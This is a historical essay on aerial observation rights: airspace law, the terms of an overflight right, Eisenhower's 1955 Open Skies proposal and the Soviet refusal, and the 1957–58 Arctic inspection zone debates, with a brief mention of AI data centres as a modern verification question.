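# Aerial observation rights from Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal to the Antarctic Treaty, the 1992 Open Skies Treaty and AI data centres

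## Who may look at a state's territory from the air

A state controls the air above its land, so flights over another country require a treaty or at least permission. Aerial observation means looking at or recording the ground from an aircraft to learn what is there. Governments have long done it in war and in secret, and since the 1950s they have also tried to do it by agreement. In July 1955 the US president, Dwight Eisenhower, made the Open Skies proposal, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. Moscow refused. Four years later both governments signed the Antarctic Treaty, which permits aerial observation of the whole continent at any time. In 1992 members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact, the rival alliances of the Cold War, signed the Treaty on Open Skies,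 accepting a limited number of observation flights over their own countries each year.

### Airspace and consent

Article 1 of the *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944) recognises that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory". Territory means the state's land and the territorial waters next to it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for the US Congress, traces this rule to the Paris Convention of 1919.

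Under Article 3 of the Chicago Convention, aircraft in military, customs or police service are state aircraft, which may not fly over another state without authorisation "by special agreement or otherwise". A treaty that grants overflight rights is such an agreement.

States can also restrict observation from private aircraft. Article 5 lets civil aircraft on non-scheduled flights cross a country without prior permission, but Article 36 allows each state to prohibit or regulate cameras in aircraft over its territory, and Article 8 requires special authorisation for aircraft without a pilot. Article 9 also lets a state close parts of its airspace for military necessity or public safety, provided the closed areas are of reasonable extent and foreign airlines face the same restrictions as its own.

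This control does not apply everywhere. The Office of Technology Assessment treated flights over Antarctica as crossing no sovereign airspace, although several states claim parts of the continent. Sovereignty also does not extend to orbit, a principle the Soviet Union accepted in a 1963 United Nations resolution, so a satellite can pass over any country without permission.

### Three ways of observing from above

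In a cooperative overflight, one state (the observing state) conducts an observation flight over another (the observed state), which has agreed to it in advance. The arrangement is usually reciprocal, so each state accepts flights over its own territory in return for the right to fly over the others.

Canada and Hungary tested the procedure in January 1990. A Canadian C-130 transport aircraft landed in Budapest, where Hungarian officials spent about four and a half hours searching it for weapons. The Canadian crew handed over its flight plan, and the Hungarians had 24 hours to clear the route. Two days after landing, the aircraft flew a figure of eight over the country for about three hours with Hungarian observers on board, passing over towns as well as Hungarian and Soviet military installations. It carried no cameras or other sensors, because the two governments wanted only to see whether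 the procedure was safe and practical, and both judged that it was.

In an unauthorised overflight, the observing state gives no warning and chooses its own cameras, but it violates the other state's airspace and risks losing the aircraft and its crew. The United States accepted that risk over the Soviet Union in the 1950s, after failing to get Soviet agreement to observation flights. A state can avoid the violation by keeping its aircraft outside the border and pointing the sensors sideways, but it then sees only the territory within their range.

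A state can observe another by satellite without its consent, even during a political dispute. Arms control negotiators use the term "national technical means" for a state's use of its own satellites and other remote sensors to check another's compliance without entering its territory. Because satellite orbits are predictable, a state can hide activities by timing them. Sidney Drell and colleagues estimated in a 1990 report to the US Defense Department, quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, that a state could hide even large activities by stopping them while a satellite passed, for perhaps 20 minutes a day in total. That estimate dates from a time when very few states had reconnaissance satellites. If the agreement allows it, an aircraft can arrive at a time less convenient for the observed state, fly below the cloud or stay over one place.

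Satellites and agreed flights also differ in who gets the pictures. A government that owns a satellite decides what to release, and US policy in 1991 was to release almost nothing, since a published image reveals how good the camera is. Photographs from an agreed flight are much easier to show in public because both sides have inspected the camera. Agreed flights could also give states without their own satellites their only independent view.

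None of these methods shows the inside of a building. As the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, inspectors have to go in to see it.

### The six terms of an overflight right

Before a state consents to observation flights, the states involved must agree on who may fly, over what area, with how much notice and with which sensors. They must also agree on who receives the images and on what grounds the observed state may refuse a flight.

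The right to observe from the air depends partly on which states belong to an agreement and partly on how many flights it allows. The Stockholm Document of 1986, an agreement among European and North American states on military openness, set a quota: no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, by air or on the ground, and no state could inspect the same country twice in one year. The host supplied both the aircraft and the crew. In the talks that led to the 1992 treaty, the Soviet Union likewise resisted foreign aircraft, arguing that a tiny hidden sensor would be very hard to find. A third country can also do the observing, as when American aircraft watched the buffer zones between Israeli and Egyptian forces in the Sinai from 1974.

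The area open to observation can be a single site or a whole country. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990), which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals, allowed inspectors a helicopter flight over a site they were visiting, for at most an hour if the site was smaller than 20 square kilometres. States can evade such limits by moving equipment outside the area. According to *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004), the Soviet Union moved 57,300 pieces of heavy equipment out of the area the treaty covered, to places where inspectors had no right to follow.

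Advance notice matters most for things that can move. NATO's opening proposal of December 1989 for what became the 1992 treaty required the observing state to announce a flight 16 hours before its aircraft landed. The crew then had up to six hours to file a route, and the host had 24 hours to inspect the aircraft and prepare for the flight. The host therefore had up to 46 hours, plus the flying time to the site, to hide a missile launcher. It would know the route only for the last 24 of those hours, and until then it would have to hide everything it wanted to conceal, wherever it was. This gives states a reason to negotiate notice of the flight and notice of the route separately. A factory can't be moved however much notice the host gets, though its operators may still be able to stop work for the day.

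What a flight can establish depends on its sensors. The usual measure is ground resolution, the size of the smallest detail an image can distinguish. A coarse image shows that an object is there, a finer one that it is a tank, and a still finer one that it is a Polish T-72. With a given camera, resolution depends on altitude, so a treaty that limits how sharp images can be may also force the aircraft to stay high. Hungary and Romania limited neither resolution nor altitude in their 1991 bilateral agreement, so their crews could fly low enough to get below cloud. The Stockholm Document was far stricter and allowed observers only binoculars and hand-held cameras.

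Sharing the images was one of the harder points to settle in 1990. The Soviet Union wanted a common centre where every party could see them. NATO governments preferred to share them only among allies, because a state that sees photographs of its own territory learns how well its camouflage worked and what the other side was looking for. The Soviet preference largely prevailed. Dunay and colleagues explain that any party to the 1992 treaty may ask for a copy of the images from any flight.

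The ordinary law of the air allows a state to close areas for military necessity, so an overflight right is worth little unless the agreement sets that excuse aside. The Stockholm Document let a host refuse only in the case of *force majeure*, an event beyond its control. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces was less strict, and let the host delay, limit or refuse helicopter flights over sensitive points as long as it opened the rest of the site. However, the Office of Technology Assessment expected that a state that suddenly barred flights over a region would draw every other means of observation to that region.

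A single strict term can make otherwise generous observation rights much less useful. Access to a whole country means little if the camera cannot distinguish a tank from a lorry, or if the host has a week to hide equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that heavily restricted flights could become purely symbolic and might even create false confidence, while very revealing flights might be more than any government would tolerate.

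### Verification and confidence-building

How much a flight has to reveal depends on whether the parties want it for verification or confidence-building. Verification means checking whether a state keeps a specific obligation, such as a limit on tanks, and the agreement defines what the crew is looking for. Confidence-building means reducing the fear of attack by letting rivals see enough of each other's forces to judge that no attack is coming, and the agreement leaves open what the crew is looking for.

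Negotiators can work out which sensors and how many flights they need when a treaty defines what the flights must look for. If the treaty limits tanks, the sensors must at least distinguish a tank from a car, and the size of the territory helps determine how many flights a search would take. When the goal is to reduce tension, nobody can calculate how many flights are needed. In the Office of Technology Assessment's view, the vagueness of this goal gave Soviet negotiators in 1990 a basis for arguing for fewer flights and weaker sensors.

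Verification has a difficulty of its own, which is that most flights find nothing. The observed state may be keeping its word. The aircraft may also have searched the wrong region, or the host may have used the notice period to hide the evidence. To draw a conclusion from a run of empty flights, the Office of Technology Assessment turned to Bayesian statistics, a method for revising a probability as evidence comes in. Let *p* be the observing state's initial estimate of the probability that the other side is cheating, and *d* the chance that a single flight would detect the cheating if it were going on. After *n* flights that find nothing, the probability of cheating is

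*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)]

As an illustration, if the initial suspicion were 20 percent and each flight had a 10 percent chance of detection, ten empty flights would lower the suspicion to about 8 percent. This assumes that each flight is independent and has the same chance of success. If the host has time to hide everything, the chance of detection, *d*, is close to zero, and no number of empty flights should change anyone's mind. Even then the flights have some effect, because hiding takes money and effort that a state might decide not to spend.

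Flights meant to build confidence need less from each photograph. The pictures only have to show that no army is massing at the border, and contact between crews and their escorts may itself help. Dunay and colleagues class such measures as operational arms control, which restrains military activities or makes them visible, whereas structural arms control limits the weapons themselves. During the Cold War, agreements on conduct and communication came before agreements that cut forces. Dunay and colleagues cautiously suggest that hostile states may need some openness before they can accept limits. They also argue that arms control is impossible between states with no confidence in each other. If that is right, states need some trust in each other before flights meant to build it can begin.

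One flight can serve both purposes, but it will also collect much information that serves neither. A crew looking for a missile silo may photograph hundreds of square miles for every hundred square feet of silo. The rest of the picture can show harvests, factories, or the position of air defences that an attacker would want to find. The Office of Technology Assessment called this collateral information and thought revealing it could matter more to a government than the cost of the flights. Soviet officials sometimes called collecting it spying.

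AI data centres, the buildings or campuses that house large numbers of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, raise the same question of who may look and on what terms. They are large and stay in one place, and an overhead camera can record part of them. But an agreement on AI would be about the computing inside, which the camera cannot record.

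## Eisenhower's 1955 proposal and the Soviet refusal

In July 1955 the heads of government of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met at Geneva for their first summit since the end of the Second World War. Disarmament was on the agenda. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons and the bombers to carry them, and each feared that the other might strike without warning.

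The Soviet Union had itself raised the danger of surprise attack that spring, in the UN subcommittee where five governments negotiated on disarmament. According to a US government chronology in the Eisenhower Library, the Soviet Union admitted in a paper of 10 May that a state could make nuclear weapons in secret, out of reach of any international inspector. It called for precautions against surprise attack and proposed posting ground inspectors at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields.

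Eisenhower agreed that no known method of inspection could prove that a country had got rid of its nuclear weapons, so a promise to abolish them could not be verified. Preparations for a large attack seemed easier to detect, because they involved airfields, bombers and troops that a camera could record.

### The advisers and the villa

Eisenhower appointed Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, as his special assistant for disarmament in March 1955. In his first full report, on 26 May, Stassen stressed protection against surprise attack and included aerial photography in any inspection system.

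Nelson Rockefeller, another special assistant to the president, convened a separate panel of experts at the Quantico marine base in Virginia. *Open Skies: The 1955 Proposal and its Current Revival* lists the two agreements the panel recommended. Under one, governments would inspect each other's military installations and weapons, with no limits on arms until they had learned whether inspection worked. The other would let aircraft of any nationality fly freely over any country for peaceful purposes, with international control points to prevent abuse. Eisenhower's eventual offer was much narrower than this second agreement because it covered only two countries. But it kept the panel's plan to start inspections before limiting arms, and the Soviets objected to that order from the first evening.

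Rockefeller's role annoyed the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. On 12 July Rockefeller gave him a booklet written for the president, "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". In *Memorandum of a Conversation Between the Secretary of State*, Dulles (1955) noted that many of its proposals departed from State Department policy. He told Rockefeller that he did not want to be secretary of state under a president who took his foreign policy from private advisers. Rockefeller replied that he would give up his job if there was no real role for him in it. Rockefeller and Stassen arrived in Geneva from Paris on the morning of 20 July, after the summit had opened.

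That same morning Eisenhower and Dulles had breakfast with the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, and his foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast, President's Villa, Geneva* (1955) shows that the Western position was still unsettled. Macmillan warned that the Soviet slogan "Ban the Bomb" would win over world opinion. The four men seemed to agree on proposing a limited trial of inspection between the opposing forces in Europe. One version would have excluded Soviet, American and British territory.

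Eisenhower said he would go further and accept mutual overflights of the United States and the Soviet Union. Dulles pointed out that this could be awkward during military exercises, and Eisenhower answered that the Russians were welcome to watch them. He did not think the United States would lose anything. He said the Russians already knew where most American installations were, and that an official American report on the atomic bomb had printed a plan of the Hanford plutonium works that would be ideal for a bomber crew.

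At six that evening the American delegation met at the president's villa. The group included Dulles, Stassen, Rockefeller, NATO's supreme commander, Alfred Gruenther, the chairman of the US chiefs of staff, Admiral Arthur Radford, and the deputy secretary of defence, Robert Anderson. The source notes to the State Department's *July 20, 1955* (1955) quote a later account of the meeting by Livingston Merchant, a senior State Department official. The delegation discussed the proposal at length. Nobody opposed it or objected to announcing it the next day, but they debated how to present it. Merchant wanted the president to speak about disarmament as a whole, since the world would expect it, and to make the overflight offer either as one section of that speech or in a separate intervention later. Eisenhower chose a general opening statement but apparently left open when in the session he would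 make the offer.

### The offer of 21 July

In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) proposed to the Soviet delegates that the United States and the Soviet Union take two steps immediately.

1. Each would give the other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments", covering the whole country from one end to the other.
2. Each would provide the other with "ample facilities for aerial reconnaissance" on its own territory. The visitors could take as many photographs as they chose and carry them home to study.

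The blueprints and photographs were meant to be used together. A state given a list of the other's airfields could photograph each one to check the list, and could search the rest of the country for unlisted airfields.

Eisenhower settled some of the six terms that define an overflight right and left others open. Only the United States and the Soviet Union would take part, and he set no quota of flights. The flights could cover all of both countries, but not their allies or their bases abroad. The aircraft would carry cameras, with no limit on resolution or altitude. The observing state would keep the pictures, and he mentioned no duty to share them. He said nothing about advance notice or grounds on which the host could refuse a flight. He also did not specify whose aircraft and crews would fly, although his word "facilities" implies that the host would at least supply the airfields.

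Eisenhower's offer was vaguer in one respect than the later treaties, but far more generous. It would have allowed unlimited photography of the United States and the Soviet Union, unlike the Stockholm Document, with its small inspection quota and hand-held cameras.

Eisenhower said the exchange would convince the world that the two countries were guarding against a great surprise attack, and would make a full system of inspection and disarmament easier to reach. He called it "but a beginning". He said the United States was ready to test methods of inspection and, once a system was shown to work, to reduce its armaments to the extent that the system could give assured results. He asked the UN subcommittee to put inspection first. The flights would therefore at first serve to build confidence, since there was no arms limit to check, and might later be used for verification.

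### Khrushchev's answer

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, chaired the session, and Stassen later recalled him saying that his government would continue to study the proposal. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, gave a more telling reply at the buffet afterwards. Eden had mentioned at breakfast the day before that Khrushchev often broke into his colleagues' conversations and took them over.

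Charles Bohlen, the US ambassador in Moscow, wrote the American record of the conversation, *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). He described the Soviet reaction, as expressed by Khrushchev, as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev was polite and said he believed Eisenhower was sincere. But he thought the proposed exchange would do nothing for disarmament or security, and would only let both countries' intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. He argued that the way to reduce tension was to reduce armaments, and that this plan would leave them where they were and even allowed for an increase.

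Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, joined the group and said that as a military man he agreed with Khrushchev. Eisenhower, who had known Zhukov since the war, remarked that Zhukov would have paid a great many roubles during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Both Soviet leaders agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure each side that the other was not about to attack.

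### Negotiation by committee and letter

The Americans still treated the question as open after that evening. On 25 August, before the UN subcommittee reconvened in New York, Stassen briefed two Soviet diplomats in Washington. He said the United States was considering panels of experts to test inspection methods at specified sites. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington* (1955), the Soviet diplomats returned to this idea two or three times, asking whether the panels would be mixed or made up of national delegations. Stassen thought they would be mixed.

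He also told them that the United States was now treating its earlier disarmament positions as "reserved and inactive", neither withdrawn nor reaffirmed, until it had studied what inspection could do. This gave Moscow reasonable grounds for suspicion, because the American government was asking for inspection as a step towards arms reductions while suspending its own positions on what those reductions should be.

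On 30 August the American delegation gave the subcommittee an outline plan for carrying out the proposal in three phases, called disclosure, inspection and evaluation. In the first, the two sides would exchange blueprints to prepare for the inspectors. The American chronology records that the Soviet Union rejected the plan, but it is unlikely to have done so immediately. Time reported that Stassen told Eisenhower in September that the Soviet Union would probably accept, because its delegates were asking the kind of questions Americans would ask about a Soviet plan.

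Bulganin's letter of 19 September was much less encouraging. He agreed that both sides needed safeguards against surprise attack and called Eisenhower sincere. But he doubted that the plan would reduce armaments, wanted inspection extended to other countries, and raised further points about nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had a heart attack five days later, so he answered only briefly at first, as the New Zealand newspaper Press noted in *Message by Bulganin* (1956).

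While Eisenhower was ill, his government responded to the Soviet complaint that his proposal left out other countries. On 7 October it offered to extend aerial inspection beyond the United States and the Soviet Union, which would have covered American bases overseas. The Soviet Union had demanded the removal of those bases alongside its own plan in May, according to the newspaper report *The West And Soviet To Take New Look At Arms Control*, in the archive Papers Past. The Soviet Union did not accept the extension.

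In his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* of 11 October, Eisenhower (1955) wrote that he hoped for agreement on his proposal "not as a cure-all" but as a way to show that neither side meant to attack. He added that the United States could also accept the ground teams Bulganin had proposed. Stassen's planning paper for the combined system suggested 20,000 to 30,000 ground observers, probably more than Bulganin had in mind. The figure startled Henry Cabot Lodge, the US representative at the United Nations. In *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, he warned that some delegations had praised the combined plan because they expected it to intrude less on sovereignty than earlier schemes.

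According to the Eisenhower Library chronology, Vyacheslav Molotov told a meeting of foreign ministers in Geneva in November that the Soviet Union would consider aerial photography as one form of control "at the concluding stage" of cutting armaments and prohibiting atomic weapons. The Soviet government was no longer ruling out aerial photography in principle, but it disagreed with the Americans, who wanted the photography to come before disarmament rather than after.

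On 16 December the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7, against Soviet opposition, for a resolution that gave priority to Eisenhower's plan, Bulganin's ground posts and any disarmament that was already feasible with safeguards. Lodge attributed the margin partly to the plan's merit and to a US Air Force exhibition across the street that had made it vivid. The sponsors had also gained votes by adding other governments' ideas to the text, which he considered harmless verbiage. He thought it helped most that Eisenhower had let the sponsors link the flights to a limited measure of disarmament, because this refuted the Soviet argument that Washington cared only about inspection.

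Despite the vote, Bulganin declined aerial inspection again on 1 February 1956. One month later Eisenhower (1956), in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, gave his full reply to the September objections. He argued that aerial inspection combined with ground teams would reduce the danger of surprise attack and so lead to arms reductions. If the other governments concerned agreed, the system would also cover the forces and facilities that both countries kept abroad. He also made a new offer that, once air and ground inspection was working satisfactorily, the United States would negotiate arrangements to stop newly produced fissionable material anywhere in the world from going into weapons.

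By October 1956, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* judged that Eisenhower's idea had "never really caught on" and that Soviet hostility to it had grown. The United States later proposed smaller zones, beginning with the Arctic.

### The Soviet objections and the American replies

Khrushchev's complaint about intelligence was well founded. A photograph of bombers parked on an airfield provides reassurance for only hours or days, until the bombers could have moved, but an enemy can use it to target the runway for years. A few flights would have been enough to map Soviet targets, whereas protection against surprise attack required flights to continue indefinitely. The blueprints would have revealed many of the same locations before the first flight.

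Eisenhower answered that the exchange was mutual. It was mutual in form, but the Americans stood to learn far more from the same number of photographs because they knew much less about Soviet installations than the Russians knew about American ones. Eisenhower's own remarks at breakfast on 20 July support the Soviet case on this point. He was willing to open the United States because the Russians could already find out most of what the flights would show them.

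Secrecy also mattered more to the Soviet Union because it was the weaker side, though Khrushchev did not give this reason at the buffet. In 1955 the United States had many more nuclear weapons and long-range bombers. If American planners could count Soviet bombers and locate every base, they could judge how weak the force was and how much of it a first strike might destroy. Without that information, they had to allow for bombers they had not found. None of the American replies of 1955–56 addressed this problem directly. The Americans could have answered that secrecy can frighten the other side into building more weapons than it would otherwise want, leaving the weaker country further behind. But Soviet leaders would still have had to give up protection they already had in return for restraint the Americans had not yet promised.

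The charge that the plan disarmed nobody was true of its first step, and Eisenhower did not deny it. He argued that inspection would make reductions possible later. This was a serious argument, because both governments had admitted that they could not detect hidden nuclear weapons, and a disarmament treaty that nobody can check may be more dangerous than none. But his plans for later reductions remained vague. In his March 1956 letter, Eisenhower wrote that it might be difficult to agree on cutting the general level of armed forces while there was no real peace in the Far East, and that he expected both countries to keep very large forces in the early phases. His offer on fissionable material was more definite, but it also depended on inspection working first.

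The Soviet alternative had the opposite weakness. If aerial photography came only at the concluding stage, the United States would have to disarm for years with ground posts as its main protection against cheating. Whichever side accepted the other's order would take its risk first and rely on a promise for the benefit. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 807th Meeting* (1955), Yugoslavia's delegate said in the December debate that the difficulty was less the substance of Eisenhower's plan than disagreement about the context in which to carry it out. He thought the two views could be reconciled. He may have been too hopeful, because the underlying Soviet fear was of exposing targets, and a new timetable would only have postponed that exposure.

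Bulganin's demand to include other countries seems to have been the least important objection, because the Americans met it within three weeks and the Soviet answer stayed the same. The demand was fair, since American bombers could reach the Soviet Union from bases that the original offer left out. The Americans also accepted Soviet ground teams, but that did not change the Soviet answer either. They never offered arms reductions before inspection, or a form of aerial photography that would leave Soviet targets hidden.

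### Sincerity, propaganda and intelligence

Historians and participants have disagreed about why Eisenhower made the offer. He may have been trying to reach the agreement he described, to embarrass Moscow, or to give an acceptable label to spying that his government meant to do anyway.

Eisenhower's private statements match his public ones. Before he addressed the conference, he told Eden and Macmillan that he would accept mutual overflights. At the buffet, with no audience to impress, he kept arguing for them after Khrushchev had turned him down. Khrushchev and Bulganin both called him sincere, perhaps out of diplomatic courtesy, though they could have refused without saying so.

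Propaganda nevertheless played a large part. Macmillan's worry about "Ban the Bomb" had come up the day before the speech, and Rockefeller had written to the president about the summit in terms of psychological strategy. About two weeks after the summit, Lodge (1955), in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, told Stassen that the proposal had won the United States a "position of unprecedented advantage". He wanted to keep up the pressure through the subcommittee and the General Assembly, without giving the Russians a chance to change the subject or the allies a chance to back out. His letter is better evidence of how the Americans used the proposal than of why Eisenhower made it. Even Lodge, though, thought world opinion would eventually bring the Soviet Union to agree, and Stassen thought acceptance likely as late as September, so neither man was simply trying to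 provoke a refusal.

The suspicion about intelligence rests largely on timing, because the United States was already developing the U-2, a spy plane built to fly over the Soviet Union without permission. A Soviet refusal could make such flights easier to justify afterwards. The breakfast and buffet records do not mention the aircraft, but this proves little, since Eisenhower would not have discussed a secret programme with Khrushchev and had reason to be careful even with allies. But Soviet consent would have given American intelligence much more than the U-2 could. Crews could have photographed as much as they liked without risking being shot down, with the blueprints to guide them.

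Eisenhower was open about wanting information. *Open Skies: The 1955 Proposal and its Current Revival* says the proposal aimed to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and, if the plan succeeded, to reduce the secrecy around Soviet military activity. The plan could not have reassured anyone without collecting intelligence, so Khrushchev was right to describe it as intelligence gathering and could still believe that Eisenhower was sincere.

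The Americans also stood to gain whether the Soviet Union accepted or refused. If Moscow had accepted, they could have photographed a closed country from the air. When it refused, it ended up on the losing side of a 56 to 7 vote. This may partly explain why nobody at the villa on 20 July spoke against the idea.

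## The proposed Arctic inspection zone, 1957–1958

The Soviet Union soon turned down Eisenhower's plan to open whole countries to aerial observation, as Dunay and colleagues write. But in November 1956 it offered to consider aerial photography in part of Europe, and in April 1957 it added eastern Siberia to the offer. From then on, the United States and the Soviet Union argued mainly about which areas to open and what each would get in return.

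### The Soviet offers

On 17 November 1956, about two weeks after Soviet troops moved to crush the uprising in Hungary, the Soviet government issued a declaration on disarmament. The government still held that aerial photography would neither verify disarmament nor prevent aggression. But because the Americans had made photography a condition of any agreement, it was ready to consider flights up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between NATO and Warsaw Pact forces, if the states concerned agreed.

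In *The Soviet Declaration on Disarmament of 17th November*, NATO's secretary general, Lord Ismay (1956), sent the allies an analysis by one member government. According to the analysis, the zone would cover all of West Germany and the Low Countries, large parts of France and some of eastern England. It would also cover East Germany, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, most of Poland and a small piece of the Soviet Union, so Moscow was mainly offering its allies' territory. The wording could also be read to include only countries with foreign troops on their soil. That would exclude Czechoslovakia, where the Soviet Union claimed to have no forces, but still include nearly all of Western Europe.

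The declaration did not fix the northern and southern limits of the zone or explain how the flights would work. It was also unclear whether the offer stood alone or depended on the rest of the Soviet programme, which included closing all foreign bases within two years. The NATO paper treated the declaration as propaganda to distract attention from Hungary, but conceded that on this one point Moscow at least appeared to be offering the Americans a compromise. Eisenhower promised to study the offer and discuss it in the UN disarmament subcommittee.

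At the subcommittee's 1957 meeting in London, the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, presented a larger plan on 30 April. The newspaper report *Russian Plan*, in the archive Papers Past, summarised it two days later. Besides a zone in Europe, the Soviet Union would open about 2.78 million square miles of its eastern territory, including Kamchatka and Sakhalin, to aerial photography in return for access to about 2.73 million square miles of the western United States and Alaska. The package also included troop cuts and a ban on using nuclear weapons. Even so, the Soviet position had changed a good deal since November 1955, when Molotov would consider aerial photography only at the end of disarmament. Zorin was now offering it as part of a first, partial agreement.

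The two areas were almost equal in size, but the Americans thought the exchange was unfair. In *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, Stassen told Zorin that the plan would open 77 percent of the United States and only 32 percent of the Soviet Union. The American part held nuclear test sites, a major atomic plant, many large air bases and important defence industries, whereas the Soviet part was less developed and had fewer forces. Stassen asked for zones that matched in area, share of national territory and military significance. Counting Canada on the American side could have reconciled the first two demands. Military significance was a matter of judgement, and each government had reason to think its own installations were more valuable.

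Officials in Washington told reporters that the Soviet areas might contain few military installations, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Soviet Offer on Arms*. The CIA's *Intelligence Appraisal of the Soviet Aerial Inspection Proposal of 26 April* (1957), a draft from 6 May about what was apparently the same offer, was less dismissive. It put the limit of the eastern zone at longitude 108° east, near Lake Baikal. CIA analysts thought that Soviet bombers, given their range at the time, would probably need airfields in this region for an effective surprise attack on the continental United States. Closing the region to them would also narrow the approaches that American air defences had to cover.

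Only a small part of the Soviet long-range bomber force was permanently based in the Arctic, and the rest could fly in at short notice. The CIA concluded that the effectiveness of inspection would depend on how often inspectors could visit and on what conditions. A region with few bombers on an ordinary day could still be the best place to look for an attack, but only if inspection flights were frequent enough to catch the bombers arriving.

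### The Arctic as a place to start

Eisenhower and his advisers settled the US position at the White House on 25 May 1957. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum From the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, the United States would first propose opening all of the Soviet Union to inspection in exchange for the continental United States, Alaska and Canada. If Moscow refused, the United States would accept a smaller zone "in order to start an inspection technique". This zone would cover roughly the area north of the Arctic Circle, without Sweden and Finland, plus the rest of Alaska, the Aleutian Islands, Kamchatka and the Kuril Islands. The *Department of State Position Paper* later added all Soviet territory east of longitude 160° east.

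Besides aircraft, the scheme included ground posts with radar to warn of an attack. Each side would also hand over a blueprint of its bases, forces and main weapons in the zone, excluding nuclear weapons. After the first year or so, the parties would add further zones until inspectors could cover the entire Soviet Union and, if politics allowed, China. Under the same policy, American negotiators were to be extremely cautious about trading more American territory for more of Siberia.

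At a press conference on 29 May, Dulles said the United States was willing to begin in a limited area such as the Arctic so that the whole process would not stall, according to a law journal article, *Polar Problems and International Law* (1958). In a thinly populated region, the two sides could agree on aircraft, routes and radar posts without first settling who would photograph Moscow or Washington. But the Americans wanted a small zone because it could grow. If Soviet leaders feared that aerial photography would expose their bomber bases, they had a reason to refuse even the first zone, since accepting it would make the next one harder to refuse.

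The allies disagreed about whether to offer the Arctic zone by itself. According to a telegram from the London talks, now in CIA files, the United States and Canada were ready to do so. The British and French delegates preferred to present the Arctic and European zones together, and the French government strongly opposed offering either one alone.

On 2 August Dulles presented the Western plan to the subcommittee on behalf of the United States, Britain, Canada and France. The New Zealand Press Association's *West's Plan on Arms* reported two versions, one covering all of North America and the Soviet Union and the other covering the territory inside the Arctic Circle and the Aleutians. Zorin responded coolly, saying parts of the plan caused surprise and misgiving. Moscow did not formally reject the Arctic version, but according to *Polar Problems and International Law* it made light of the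 idea, treating the area as a wilderness of polar bears that did not deserve serious discussion.

On 29 August the Western governments included the northern zone in a disarmament package whose provisions they declared inseparable, so Moscow could not accept Arctic flights without accepting everything else. The American *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, written after that autumn's General Assembly, noted that friendly governments as well as the Soviet bloc had criticised the inseparability clause. The US ambassador in Moscow believed that the Soviets genuinely wanted a first agreement, but that they saw the August package as heavily weighted in the West's favour. Stassen, too, came to favour separate offers. Records in the nuclear documents archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, show that he recommended to the National Security Council a zone covering eastern Siberia, the Arctic, western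 Canada and the north-western United States. He saw some real hope that Moscow would accept it, perhaps because, unlike the Arctic zone, it included part of the American mainland.

### The Security Council, April and May 1958

American bomber flights revived the proposal for an Arctic zone in the spring of 1958. United Press had reported that the US Strategic Air Command sent nuclear-armed aircraft towards the Soviet Union in response to alarms. Under a procedure called "fail safe", the crews turned back at a set point unless ordered to continue. On 18 April the Soviet Union cited these reports in a complaint to the UN Security Council and asked it to stop the flights.

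American officials did not at first plan to answer with a proposal. *Memorandum From Walmsley (IO) to Herter*, prepared for the State Department's leadership, advised getting through the debate quickly without any resolution. Walmsley listed some advantages of having one ready, such as seizing the initiative and drawing attention to Soviet intransigence. But he assumed there was no time to separate the Arctic zone from the August package, because Washington would have to make a new decision and consult its allies, including Canada and Denmark, whose territory was involved.

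Dulles soon decided to propose the Arctic zone separately. According to the US State Department's *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Quarles and John Foster Dulles*, he told Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, that the United States would ask why Moscow did not agree to an inspection zone if it found the Arctic so dangerous. The zone would be the one the government had approved in 1957. Dulles was sure the Soviets would veto the idea and said this would put the United States in the position it wanted.

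The United States submitted its text, S/3995, on 28 April (*Draft resolution*, 1958). It called for prompt technical talks on setting up the northern zone. Press (1958) reported on the eve of the debate that the subcommittee's five members would take part, along with Norway and Denmark, which held Greenland. Sweden proposed an amendment under which the talks could also prepare for a discussion of disarmament at a summit. The Americans accepted it after persuading the Swedes to write "a summit conference" instead of "the summit conference", which avoided suggesting that the United States had already agreed to hold one.

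The UN Security Council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958) records that on 2 May ten members voted for the American draft and only the Soviet Union voted against. That one vote blocked the resolution because the Soviet Union was a permanent member. Lodge counted this as the eighty-third Soviet veto. He said the inspection zone would have dealt with exactly the danger Moscow complained of, and that the complaint looked like an attempt to keep American bombers on the ground, where a surprise attack could destroy them.

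Arkady Sobolev, the Soviet delegate, replied that the zone would not stop the flights. He accused the Americans of forcing a vote whose result they already knew, just to get a Soviet vote against them. The Council then rejected his own draft by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining. The draft asked the United States to stop sending nuclear-armed aircraft towards other countries' frontiers and recommended an early summit that would also discuss surprise attack. The British delegate, Pierson Dixon, objected that this would postpone any action on surprise attack.

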